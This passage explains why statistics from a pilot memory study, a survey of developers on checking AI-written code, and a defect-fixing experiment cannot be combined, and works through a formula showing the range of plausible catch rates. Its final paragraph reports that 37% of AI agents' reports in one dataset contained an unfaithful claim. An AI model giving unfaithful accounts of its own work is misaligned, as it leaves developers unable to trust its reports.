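The figures from these studies should not be combined into an estimate of how well developers check, because they measure different things. Among pilots who had just shut down a healthy engine, 67% recalled a sign of fire that had never appeared. Among surveyed developers, 48% said they always check AI code before committing it. In 39% of 71 tasks, done by 36 people, the participant fixed a silent defect.

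The last two figures can't be multiplied to estimate the share of silent defects that developers catch (0.48 × 0.39, or about 19%). That would ignore every check made by the other 52% of developers, who may check nine changes out of ten. It would also treat 39% as the success rate of a check, but in six of the 71 tasks the participant made no check beyond the required tests. The 39% also depends on which defects the researchers planted, since participants fixed 8% of one kind and 75% of another.

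Suppose that the 48% really do always check, that the others check a share q of their changes, and that a check finds a share d of the defects. If everyone handles the same number of changes, developers catch

(0.48 + 0.52q) × d

of the defects. With q = 0 and d = 0.08, that is about 4%. With q = 0.9 and d = 0.75, it is about 71%. Both pairs of values are compatible with the survey and within the range of the experiment, so the 19% tells us almost nothing.

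Applying the 67% to developers would be worse, because it assumes that a habit reported in a survey is like a pilot's memory of one emergency, and that developers who had made no mistake would misremember as often as pilots who had made one. The true figure for developers could be 5% or 80%.

A single study can give very different impressions depending on whether results are reported per report or per claim. In Yang and colleagues' data, 37% of agents' reports contained an unfaithful claim, but about four-fifths of the claims were faithful. A developer deciding whether to accept a whole report needs the first figure, while one deciding whether to believe a particular sentence in it needs the second.
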